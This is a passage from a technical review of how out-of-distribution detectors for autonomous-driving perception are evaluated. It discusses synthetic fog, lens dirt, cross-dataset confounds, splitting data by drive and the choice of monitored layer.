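The fog in the common suite comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures. This fog doesn't depend on distance, so it can cover a car ten metres away as thickly as a building at the end of the street. In real fog, the nearby car stays fairly clear while the building fades.

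Whether a corruption accounts for scene geometry affects how perception networks perform. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested object detectors on general photographs with both the common corruptions and a set that accounts for scene geometry. Under most corruptions, the detectors' precision was much lower but still reasonable. They seemed to fail completely under a few of the geometric ones, including fog.

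Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis and colleagues made from the Cityscapes images, uses the same formula as FogDrive, in which a pixel's foggy color is scene color × t + airlight × (1 − t), where airlight is the scattered light and t = exp(−βd). If β = 0.02 per metre and a car is 50 metres away, then βd = 1 and t = exp(−1), or about 0.37. Suppose the car has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the road beside it 100 and the airlight 220. The car's new value is 60 × 0.37 + 220 × 0.63, or about 161, and the road's is about 176. The difference between them shrinks from 40 to 15, so the detector has less contrast for finding the car's outline.

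Sakaridis and colleagues produced five fog densities. Michaelis and colleagues tested a detector trained on clear Cityscapes images on only the three lightest, and the last column gives its average precision. Without fog, the detector scored 36.4%.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | t at 50 metres | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 0.78 | 30.2% |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 0.61 | 25.1% |
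| 0.02 | about 150 m | 0.37 | 18.7% |
| 0.03 | about 100 m | 0.22 | not tested |
| 0.06 | about 50 m | 0.05 | not tested |

One passage in Michaelis and colleagues' paper gives the strongest fog they used as β = 0.2, which would cut visibility to 15 metres. Their table lists 0.02, which matches the dataset paper. The two densest versions match the visibilities of FogDrive's heavier fog, so how much the datasets overlap depends on which versions a tester picks.

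The formula requires a distance for every pixel, which is hard to get for real photographs. Cityscapes has depth estimates from a pair of cameras, but they contain large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded depth values where the two camera images disagreed. They then divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar color and fitted a flat plane to every patch with enough valid depth. They gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar color. Finally, they converted depth to distance, computed t and smoothed it without blurring across the edges in the photograph.

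Sakaridis and colleagues trained a segmentation network further on the synthetic fog and tested it on real fog. The network scored 37.8% when they made the synthetic fog from the repaired depth, compared with 36.2% when they filled each hole in the depth with the nearest valid value.

*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) describes surface textures that leak into the fog of Foggy Cityscapes, and introduces a version, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, that uses object labels to align the fog's edges with the objects' edges. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to rendered scenes with perfect depth. Its fog looks more realistic, but its frames are not photographs. A monitor might react to the leaked textures as well as to the fog, and running it on both Foggy Cityscapes and the DBF version would be an easy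 way to check.

Most Cityscapes images show bright weather with sharp shadows, which make the added fog look unrealistic. The program also sometimes picks a pixel that isn't sky when it estimates the airlight from the image. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected a refined set of 550 images with an overcast sky and a correctly chosen sky pixel, but only 52 of these belong to the validation set. With 52 normal frames, the threshold for FPR95 depends on the two or three highest scores. A tester can use all 500 validation images instead, but these include foggy streets with sunny shadows, which a monitor could flag because of that unrealistic combination rather than the fog itself.

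### Effects on the lens and the sensor

Dirt or water on the lens can do without a depth map. The program lays a picture of the dirt over the frame:

observed color = (1 − m) × scene color + m × dirt color

The opacity m depends only on a pixel's position in the image, so the same smudge hides a near pedestrian and a distant truck equally. The common suite's frost corruption works this way, laying a partly transparent photograph of frost over the scene. Clear water drops are harder to imitate because they bend light and show a distorted piece of the scene behind them.

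The 15 standard corruptions don't include water drops or mud on the lens. Michaelis and colleagues provide spatter only as one of four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the final test, whereas *DRIVE-C* includes both lens occlusion and glare. In a recorded drive, the tester should also keep a smudge in the same position from frame to frame, because real dirt stays fixed to the lens.

A second study from Linz, *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), examined OOD detectors under sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur. All the detectors showed weaknesses. Most surprisingly, changing a single pixel, as happens when a camera sensor ages, could noticeably alter a detector's performance.

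A damaged pixel is a problem for a monitor because it appears in every frame. Snow raises the novelty score for a few hours, but a stuck pixel could shift it permanently, and a threshold set when the car was new would no longer give the intended rate of false alarms. One damaged pixel should not affect object detection, so an alarm would be of little use to the driver, although it might be useful to a workshop.

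*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treats white pixels and Gaussian noise as sensor failures that a monitor should detect. On Cityscapes frames, its method separated the damaged images better as the damage increased. This fits the Linz result if the method reacts in proportion to the damage, but with the smallest faults, a tester has to decide whether a reaction counts as a success or a false alarm.

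### Nine detectors under weather and attack

A benchmark presented in April 2026 at AST, a software-testing conference, compared nine out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on simulated and real driving images. Earlier driving studies had often tested only detectors that reconstruct the image. The nine detectors belong to four families. Three of the families base their scores on reconstruction error, the density of the training data, and distance from the training features, respectively. The fourth uses GANs, pairs of networks trained against each other, one to generate images and the other to tell them from real ones.

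The benchmark generated its OOD frames automatically with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. It measured AUROC, AUPR, computing time and the F1 score at five thresholds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

Distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently across the datasets and types of shift, with density-based ones close behind. Reconstruction-based and GAN-based detectors varied more and were less reliable under attacks and complex changes. Hell and colleagues similarly found that feature distance did fairly well and reconstruction error failed in some scenarios.

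An adversarial attack is a tiny change chosen to make a particular network fail, whereas a corruption is generated without any information about the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy over the corruptions, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst small change. Attacks alter features a lot while barely changing the pixels, which probably explains part of the advantage of detectors that measure distance between features. Fog changes the pixels much more, which helps detectors that reconstruct the image. For a fleet operator mainly worried about weather, the results on the three weather transformations matter more than an overall ranking that includes the attacks.

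### When a corrupted frame is out-of-distribution

The AST benchmark counts a frame as OOD if a program has transformed it. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes two other criteria. Under the first, an image is OOD only if it shows a kind of object absent from the training data. The second, which Guérin and colleagues recommend, is based on the network's errors.

Suppose a tester has 100 clear frames and adds light fog to a copy of each. All the objects belong to known classes. The perception network fails on 5 of the clear frames and 8 of the foggy ones, and the monitor flags every foggy frame and no clear one.

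| What counts as OOD | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any corrupted frame | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Any frame with an unknown class | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Any frame the network gets wrong | 8 | 92 | 5 |

The monitor behaves the same way in all three rows, but it is rated perfect, useless or mediocre depending on the row. Real detectors do react to changes that don't change the network's output. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in slightly on a photograph of an ostrich, the network's prediction stayed the same, but two modern detectors shifted the image's rank against images of unknown classes by 38.4% and 39.6%.

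How well a monitor scores on weak fog depends heavily on how the frames are labeled. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* found that its method detected light fog on Cityscapes poorly, and attributes this to the nature of the problem, since such frames differ only slightly from normal ones. Detection improved as the fog did more harm to the segmentation network, which is sensible behavior if the monitor is judged by the network's errors.

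The clean frames need checking as well. For a monitor of vision-based landing, Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions at three severities to 2,212 rendered runway images. They note that the uncorrupted test images already included some that were out-of-distribution and some outside the network's competence.

Whether a corrupted frame is OOD also depends on the network's training data. Many perception networks train on deliberately altered images (augmentation), and a foggy frame is not OOD for a network that trained on such fog. Sakaridis and colleagues fine-tuned segmentation networks, each on synthetic fog of a single density, and tested them on all the other densities. Performance was fairly stable from clear air up to the training density and dropped in denser fog, so for a network trained at β = 0.02, a frame with thinner fog at β = 0.01 is close to ordinary input.

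Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the suite's corruptions and to say so if they do. A production team has no reason to follow this request, since fog in the training data makes the car safer. If the team trains on fog, its testers have to fit the monitor on the augmented frames too, because a monitor fitted only on clear frames will raise alarms about fog that the perception network handles well. Keser and colleagues' monitor has the same mismatch because it uses a separate pre-trained model, and neither that model nor the clear frames reflect the perception network's augmentation.

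Training augmentation can change how much a corruption degrades a detector, even when the two are unrelated. When Michaelis and colleagues added training images repainted in the style of random paintings, the detector kept 72% of its clear-weather precision in the β = 0.02 fog, compared with 51% before, although it had not been trained on fog. Whether a monitor should raise an alarm in that fog therefore depends on the network in the car and cannot be determined in advance from a dataset alone.

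Other benchmarks follow the convention of *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* and treat corrupted frames of known classes as ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark of OOD detectors, includes tests of this type. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the 15 common corruptions at severity 5 to images of both known and unknown classes. They reasoned that snow falls on familiar and unfamiliar vehicles alike.

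When both sets have the same corruption, detectors can no longer use it to tell the sets apart. Those that compare features with stored training statistics fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. Lee and colleagues' method keeps two running averages of recent features, one for frames it classifies as familiar and one for the rest, and scores each new frame by which average is closer. It beat the earlier detectors by at least 9 percentage points of AUROC on the corrupted ImageNet sets. In the main tests, half the images in every batch showed unknown classes, a much larger share than a car would normally encounter.

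A detector that scores 0.5 in this test may still be a good shift monitor, because it may give every snowy frame a high novelty score. The running averages have the opposite risk, because the alarm about the snow could fade as they adapt to it. To serve both purposes, testers can report corrupted frames of known classes as a separate group, with the monitor's alarm rate next to the perception network's error rate at each severity.

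## Using another driving dataset as the shifted set

Cross-dataset transfer provides an OOD set without a simulator or fog program. The tester fits the monitor on the training frames of one driving dataset, usually Cityscapes or KITTI, uses that dataset's held-out frames as the ID set, and labels every frame of another dataset OOD. Researchers have paired KITTI with DDAD to test depth networks, and some monitors score almost perfectly when the Indian Driving Dataset is the OOD set. All the frames are real, so a monitor can't succeed by detecting computer graphics or synthetic fog, but it can still succeed by detecting a difference in cameras.

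### What changes between two datasets

Switching to another driving dataset changes the city, and often the season and weather too. KITTI contains only sunny days, according to *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021), while nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and the Waymo Open Dataset (several American cities) cover various weather conditions and times of day. A new city may also have new kinds of vehicle. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* criticises standard large-scale OOD tests for mixing covariate and semantic shift in this way.

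The camera, lens and image size also change. Cityscapes frames are 2048 by 1024 pixels, while those of KITTI-360, a later dataset from the KITTI project, are 1408 by 376. Fitting both to a network with a fixed input size requires different cropping, padding or shrinking. Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*, found that adding KITTI images to nuScenes training data "completely confounded" a depth network, which they attributed to the cameras' different focal lengths.

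Lidar data differs just as much between datasets. According to *MDT3D* (2023), KITTI and Waymo use 64 laser beams and nuScenes uses 32. A car has an average of 253 lidar points in KITTI, 108 in nuScenes and 530 in Waymo. The average car is also 3.9 metres long in KITTI and 4.6 metres in the other two.

Labelling rules also vary, and *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) describes limited agreement on classes across driving datasets. These differences affect any check of whether a monitor's alarms coincide with the network's errors, because a prediction that is correct under the training dataset's rules can count as an error under the new dataset's rules. They don't affect the monitor's novelty score, which is computed without labels.

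Some researchers avoid the protocol for these reasons. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a study of 3D object detection, rejected nuScenes as a test set, partly because sensor setups differ between datasets. It used CARLA instead, with identical sensors for both sets, so that only the new objects differed.

### The confounding argument

The main objection to cross-dataset tests has three steps:

1. Traces that have nothing to do with driving, such as compression or the original image size, are enough to tell two datasets apart.
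2. The benchmark gives a monitor credit for any difference between the ID and OOD sets, whatever its source.
3. So a monitor can get a high score without detecting the shifts that make a perception network fail.

AUROC depends only on how a monitor's scores rank the frames, so there is little to dispute about the credit the monitor receives. It is still unclear how strong the traces are and whether monitors respond to them.

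The best-known evidence comes from web photographs. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from, using a million images from each. It was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

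Liu and He suspected low-level traces and tried to destroy them. They damaged all the images, then trained and tested the network again:

| Change to every image | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong color changes | 80.2% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

Compression artifacts should not survive much of this, and Liu and He concluded that low-level traces are not the main cause. They also found that the network's learned features were somewhat useful for recognising objects. A simple classifier using them correctly classified 27.7% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 6.7% using features from an untrained network.

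In April 2026, Saleknia and Sabokrou replied in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that this damage leaves one trace largely intact. The collections differ in their original image sizes, and resizing an image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves a pattern that depends on its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same task and gave them 1,000 computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks each assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size more typical of CC, they each assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

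Saleknia and Sabokrou then shrank the real images to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224, to blur the resizing pattern. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In another test, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences reached 88–89%, better than networks trained on the photographs themselves. But the differences also contain the fine edges of objects, so this last result can't be attributed to the resizing pattern alone.

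The two studies are compatible if both kinds of cue exist. Original resolution clearly leaves a usable fingerprint after resizing, since the textures contain no other cue. But accuracy was still about twice the chance level after the extra resizing step, and Liu and He's network reached 68.4% on 32 by 32 pixel images. Some of that accuracy probably comes from content.

The resizing method can affect OOD detectors' results even when the images are otherwise the same. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) used thumbnail photographs as the ID set and shrank one collection of larger scene photographs to match, using several interpolation methods. Detectors' scores varied strikingly between the versions. Existing detectors wrongly accepted unusually few OOD images when the photographs were shrunk with the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel.

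### What would have to hold for driving data

Liu and He deliberately left out collections about a single scenario, including city-street images, so their study doesn't cover driving data. The argument carries over to driving datasets only if they differ consistently in their traces, those traces reach the layer the monitor reads, and the novelty score responds to them.

Driving datasets very likely differ from one another in consistent ways. A web collection mixes images from many cameras, whereas a driving dataset often comes from a few identical ones with a single image size, which should make the camera traces in its images more uniform. Jaipuria and colleagues trained a network to tell five lane-detection datasets apart, using 6,000 images from each, and found clear signatures. The signatures weakened when they replaced half the images in two of the datasets with synthetic ones. However,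 their test doesn't separate camera traces from real differences between roads.

Traces of image processing and of the camera also reach the late layers of at least some networks. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 pre-trained image networks. A simple classifier could identify the level of compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy from the features of networks trained to match images with text. Classifiers using these networks' features also identified the camera's manufacturer, from nine options, more than 20% of the time when a mask hid 95% of the image. Features from networks trained on images alone, without labels, generally contained the least information about processing. The camera sensitivity of a monitor that reads a separate pre-trained model, like that of Keser and colleagues, could therefore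 depend on which model it reads.

It is less obvious that a novelty score would respond, because a monitor has no labels showing which dataset each frame comes from. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave a network without such labels the same photographs before and after an AI upscaler had sharpened them. A classifier trained on the network's features separated the two versions with 76.6% accuracy, but clustering the features gave 50.0%, which is chance. So a trace can be present in the features but too small to dominate the distances between them. A monitor may be more sensitive than clustering, though, because it is fitted on one dataset and learns what that dataset looks like.

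### A novelty score that recognised the dataset

Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this directly on driving video. They wanted to find clips worth a human reviewer's time, such as those with reckless driving, among hours of routine footage. A frozen video network turned each complete clip into a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained a small additional network, on nuScenes clips only, to predict this list from the clip with half of each image hidden. The novelty score was one minus the cosine between the predicted and actual lists.

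The cross-dataset test had 32 routine clips from nuScenes and 32 review-worthy clips, of which 13 came from Waymo, 9 from BDD100K and 10 from nuScenes. The score achieved an average precision of 0.89, where chance is 0.50. The same trained network then ranked 83 nuScenes clips, 20 of them review-worthy, with an average precision of 0.29, where chance is 0.24. When used to detect which dataset a clip came from, the score had an AUROC of 0.965. It averaged 0.103 on Waymo and BDD100K clips and 0.027 on nuScenes clips.

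Telling the datasets apart is enough to explain the good result. A score that ranks the 22 clips from Waymo and BDD100K first and then orders all the nuScenes clips at random uses no information about what happens in a clip, yet its expected average precision on the cross-dataset test is about 0.90.

A classifier trained on human labels did better on the nuScenes test, with an average precision of 0.50, and Pavuluri and colleagues concluded that the features contain the information but the novelty score misses it. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, since the classifier's AUROC was 0.66, against 0.63 for a plain nearest-neighbour distance. The drop from 0.89 to 0.29 is the firmer finding, but it doesn't show which trace identified the dataset, and the difference could come from the cities as well as the cameras.

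A shift monitor can reasonably raise an alarm on footage from a different camera, because its purpose is to flag input unlike the training data, whether or not the events shown are unusual. Such footage can also harm performance. A lane detector that Jaipuria and colleagues trained on one dataset scored 85.6% there and 3.2% on another. But a car in a fleet keeps its camera, so its operator needs to know whether the monitor detects fog, darkness or an unfamiliar city through that camera. A monitor can do very well in a cross-dataset test without detecting these changes.

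Adding more foreign datasets does not separate a change of camera from other kinds of shift. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) trained classifiers to separate two collections of general images, which they did almost perfectly. When a third collection replaced the shifted one, accuracy fell to 68%, where chance is 50%. They therefore recommend tuning a detector on one out-of-distribution (OOD) set and testing it on another. This keeps the detector from relying on one dataset's quirks, but if every OOD set comes from a foreign camera, a monitor that reacts to foreign cameras will still pass.

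### Three networks on six evaluation sets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, used the network's performance to decide whether a dataset is OOD. They took three segmentation networks that others had trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one with a small MobileNet backbone and the other with a larger ResNet. To test how well the networks performed in new places, they sorted four datasets by location. Cityscapes groups its images by city, while KITTI-360 and A2D2, a dataset from Audi, include GPS positions. For BDD100K, they had to match image names with a second part of the dataset that lists positions.

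Henriksson and colleagues' monitor works on single pixels. For each pixel, the network outputs a probability for each of 19 classes. The researchers collected these outputs for up to a million correctly classified training pixels per class and computed their mean and covariance. On a new image, the monitor measures the Mahalanobis distance between a pixel's output and the mean for its predicted class, and rejects the pixel if the distance exceeds a threshold.

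Two quantities, coverage and risk, describe the result. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the monitor accepts. Risk is one minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of correctly labelled pixels of a class divided by the number that either the network or the human annotator assigned to it. Suppose an image has 1,000 labelled pixels. The network correctly labels 90 as car, wrongly labels 10 as car and misses 20 car pixels. Its IoU for cars is 90/120, or 75%, so the risk is 25%. If the monitor rejects 8 of the false car pixels, 12 of the missed ones and 5 of the correct ones, IoU rises to 85/95, risk falls to about 11% and coverage is 97.5%.

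A stricter threshold should lower both risk and coverage. Henriksson and colleagues count an evaluation set as in-distribution if some threshold keeps risk at or below 15% while coverage stays at or above 50%. They chose these limits as an example of a safety requirement. The last three columns give the coverage that remained at 15% risk:

| Evaluation set | Place | Images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
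| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes validation | Germany | 500 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 training | Karlsruhe | 49,004 | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360 validation | Karlsruhe | 12,276 | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | South-east Germany | 41,277 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, USA | West and east coasts | 3,281 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | Eight districts | 362 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

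All three networks pass on Cityscapes and fail on A2D2 and both parts of BDD100K. The KITTI-360 validation set is in-distribution for two networks and OOD for the third. Under this definition, whether a dataset is in-distribution depends on the network and the monitor. That suits a safety engineer, but it makes the labels useless for comparing monitors by AUROC, because a worse monitor can turn an in-distribution set into an OOD set. A small change in the permitted risk can also change the verdict. The ResNet version of DeepLab would have passed on A2D2 if the permitted risk had been 15.24%.

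The AUROC for separating correct pixels from wrong ones by distance was 0.88 to 0.89 within the Cityscapes validation images but only 0.54 to 0.73 within BDD100K. So the monitor was worst at finding errors on the sets where errors were most common. For PSPNet, a stricter threshold raised the risk on several sets, which means it removed correct pixels at a higher rate than wrong ones.

These results are probably optimistic for a monitor in a car, which would need one threshold for all images, chosen in advance. Henriksson and colleagues instead tried 60 thresholds on each image, spread between that image's smallest and largest distances, and averaged the outcomes. They say this is infeasible online and shows the method at its best.

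Sorting the datasets by place did not isolate the effect of place, because they also differ in labelling and camera direction. A2D2 comes from Germany, like most of Cityscapes, yet every network failed on it. Henriksson and colleagues suspect that its labels hurt the results, because they split some broad classes into finer ones, for example by separating drivable cobblestones from ordinary road. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes labelling style, and the networks mostly passed on it. BDD100K's labels also match those of Cityscapes, but not all of its cameras face forward.

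The comparison within BDD100K is cleaner, since its American and Israeli parts share a labelling scheme. IoU fell by 23 to 36 percentage points, depending on the network, from the Cityscapes validation images to the American part. The further drop on the Israeli part was less than 2 points for two networks and 5.6 for the third. IoU was already low on the American images, which left less room for a further drop, but the results fit the suspicion that changing the dataset matters more than changing the country. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that differences in sensors, scenes and image quality make their comparison unfair, and suggest retraining the networks on images from several datasets.

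### Splitting one dataset instead

A tester can avoid most of these differences by taking both sets from the same dataset. Suppose a monitor's average novelty score is 1 on clear frames from dataset A, 2 on night frames from A, 6 on clear frames from dataset B and 7 on night frames from B. A test of A's clear frames against B's night frames shows a gap of 6, but darkness accounts for only 1 of that. Only a test within A or within B isolates the effect of darkness. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend drawing both classes from every source for the same reason.

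Splitting one dataset by weather or time of day keeps the camera and the labelling rules fixed. nuImages, a companion to nuScenes with 93,000 labelled images, includes scenes in rain, in snow and at night, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). The tester still has to check that the rainy frames show the same sort of streets as the dry ones.

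Splitting by city measures the effect of unfamiliar streets. With nuScenes, a tester could fit the monitor on Boston data and test it on Singapore data, where people drive on the other side of the road. If a different car recorded each city, though, the camera also changes, and the tester can't separate its effect from that of the streets.

A split by vehicle is most useful as a control. If two cars with the same type of camera drive the same roads in the same weather, a good monitor should barely distinguish them, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. A higher AUROC would mean the monitor reacts to small differences between individual cameras, which would cause false alarms throughout a fleet.

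These designs produce smaller shifts than a change of dataset, so monitors will usually look worse. They also provide fewer frames, since a single dataset may contain snow from only a few drives.

### Frames from the same drive

Whichever split a tester uses, all frames from one drive must go to the same side. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if a tester assigns frames at random, most ID test frames will have a near-copy in the fitting data, and a monitor that measures distance to the nearest training frame will give them very small distances.

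The damage may not show up in AUROC. Suppose the near-copies get novelty scores of about 1, clear frames from a new drive about 2, and foggy frames about 4. AUROC for fog is perfect whether the ID set contains the near-copies or the new drive. But a threshold set to accept 95% of the near-copies might be 1.5, and the monitor would then raise an alarm throughout every ordinary new drive.

As with simulated drives, the frame count also overstates the evidence, and a formula gives a rough idea of how much. If n frames come from drives of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two frames from the same drive, the effective number of independent frames is

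n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

*Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022) lists the number of scenes and frames in three datasets. The last column assumes that ρ is 0.9:

| Dataset | Scenes | Frames | Frames per scene | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 22 | 15,000 | 682 | 24 |
| nuScenes | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 | about 1,100 |
| Waymo Open | 1,150 | 230,000 | 200 | about 1,300 |

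KITTI's 15,000 frames then provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. Four scenes held out as the ID set contain about 2,700 frames, and FPR95 allows the monitor to reject 5% of them, or 136 frames. That is a fifth of one drive, so one unusual stretch of road could determine the threshold. The effective number of independent frames is even lower for weather, because all of KITTI's frames show sunny days.

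Keeping each drive in a single set can create a new imbalance when there are few drives. *DRIVE-C* assigns each of its ten scenarios whole to one set, which prevents leakage, but all three night scenarios ended up in the test set, and the freeway and the parking lot in the development set. A threshold chosen on the development set would therefore be chosen without any night data.

Pavuluri and colleagues also kept training and test scenes separate. Their 437 labelled training clips came from only 38 scenes. If the 83 test clips had a similar number of clips per scene, they came from about seven scenes, and one or two unusual scenes could account for the gap between 0.29 and chance.

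## How the monitored layer changes the result

A monitor's score depends on which network layer it reads. In one test of a depth network, FPR95 ranged from 36% to 95% across layers on the same frames.

### What each layer keeps

Early layers respond to color, contrast and fine texture, so fog, darkness and sensor noise change their activations directly. Training shapes the later layers to suit the task. A detector that has to find cars in sun and shade works best if its late features are similar in both, so much of the information about lighting is lost by the later layers.

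In a much simplified detector, one early feature measures the strength of the edges around a car, which is 10 in clear air, 5 in light fog and 2 in dense fog. One late feature is 1 if the edge strength exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. In light fog, the early feature falls by half but the late one stays at 1, so the detector still finds the car and only a monitor on the early layer can detect the fog. In dense fog, the late feature drops to 0 and the detector misses the car. The late feature is also 0 on empty roads, which are common in the training data, so a monitor on the late layer could accept the frame despite the missed car.

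In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a large image classifier trained on ImageNet. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each of several layers to represent that layer's activations with a small number of active features. When they plotted these features in two dimensions, corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones in the final layer. In earlier layers, especially the fourth and seventh, the corrupted images separated more clearly and formed clusters by type of corruption.

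New kinds of object should behave differently. An unfamiliar vehicle still consists of ordinary edges, paint and glass, so its early activations may look normal. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored every layer of a classifier for thumbnail photographs. The best layers for unknown classes tended to lie late in the network, while the first layers looked promising for corruptions. These are some of their AUROC values for corrupted images:

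| Corruption | Output layer | Best hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Fog | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Motion blur | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The score in both columns is the energy, −log Σ exp(aᵢ), where the aᵢ are the layer's activations, and a higher energy normally means a less familiar image. The right-hand column is an upper bound that no real monitor could count on reaching, because Guglielmo and Masana picked the best hidden layer knowing which images were shifted. They also reversed the score in layers where the shifted images had lower energy than the normal ones, so that an AUROC of 0.10 became 0.90. A monitor in a car would need both the layer and the direction of the score set correctly in advance.

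### Five inputs to one depth monitor

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Systems* (2023), Christidis, Charalampakis and colleagues compared monitored layers on driving data. They monitored Monodepth2, a network that estimates depth from a single image, after training it on KITTI. Its encoder extracts features in four "layers", each a block of several layers, and its decoder turns the features into a depth map.

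To build the monitor, they ran the KITTI training images through the finished depth network and saved the activations of one encoder layer together with the final depth map. They then trained a second network to reproduce the depth map from those activations alone. This second network is an image translator with a different architecture, and it learned against an adversary that tried to tell its depth maps from the originals. During driving, both networks produce a depth map, and the novelty score is their average disagreement over the P pixels:

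s = (1/P) · Σ |Dₚ − D̃ₚ|

If the depth network outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four pixels and the translator outputs 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 0.05. The translator has learned to match the depth network on familiar frames. Because the two networks have different architectures and training, they are unlikely to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar frames, so their disagreement should grow. The method doesn't need true depth measurements.

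Christidis and colleagues trained five translators, one on the raw image and one on each encoder layer, and tested them with KITTI as the ID set and DDAD or Cityscapes as the OOD set:

| Translator's input | DDAD: FPR95 | DDAD: AUROC | Cityscapes: FPR95 | Cityscapes: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw image | 84% | 0.78 | 58% | 0.85 |
| Layer 1 | 95% | 0.76 | 64% | 0.86 |
| Layer 2 | 53% | 0.89 | 46% | 0.91 |
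| Layer 3 | 36% | 0.94 | 46% | 0.90 |
| Layer 4 | 74% | 0.86 | 76% | 0.79 |

The middle layers perform best on both datasets. Layer 1 has a higher FPR95 than the raw image, and layer 4 is better than the raw image on DDAD but worse on Cityscapes.

One plausible explanation applies only to this method. A translator that receives the raw image or layer 1 has almost the same information as the depth network, so its output may closely match that network's even on foreign streets. At layer 4, the encoder has shrunk the 640 × 192 image to a grid of about 20 × 6 cells. The translator then has to infer the fine detail, and its output may differ from the depth network's on normal frames too. A monitor that measures distance from the mean would have neither problem, and might rank the same layers differently.

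Both OOD sets also come from cameras other than KITTI's. The table may therefore show which layer best detects a change of camera, and a different layer could be best at detecting fog in images from KITTI's own camera.

### When the test data pick the layer

Christidis and colleagues chose layer 3 because it gave consistently good results on DDAD and Cityscapes, and they used those same results to compare their method with other detectors. The best competing detector had an FPR95 of 61% on DDAD and 74% on Cityscapes. Layers 2 and 3 did better than this detector on both datasets, and layer 4 did worse on both. Layer 1 did much worse on DDAD but better on Cityscapes.

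The paper reports results for every layer, so a reader can choose the layer more fairly by selecting it on one OOD set and testing it on the other. Selecting on DDAD gives layer 3, which has an FPR95 of 46% on Cityscapes. On Cityscapes, layer 3 has the best FPR95 by only 0.14 percentage points, and layer 2 has the best AUROC. Choosing layer 2 would raise the FPR95 on DDAD from 36% to 53% and reduce the method's lead over its best competitor there from 25 percentage points to 9.

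Picking the best of several layers inflates the score even when the layers are equally good. Suppose five layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the five measured values will average about 0.835, or about 0.87 with 60 layers. In practice, all layers process the same frames, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. But driving datasets contain few independent drives, so the random errors are larger than they would be if every frame were independent.

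Guglielmo and Masana's results show how much the choice of layer can matter. On OOD sets very different from the training images, the output layer had an average AUROC of 0.91, while the best hidden layer, chosen using the OOD data, had 0.96. This advantage disappeared when they combined the layers' energies without using the OOD data, as the best of three methods reached 0.89. They describe the problem of selecting a layer as unsolved.

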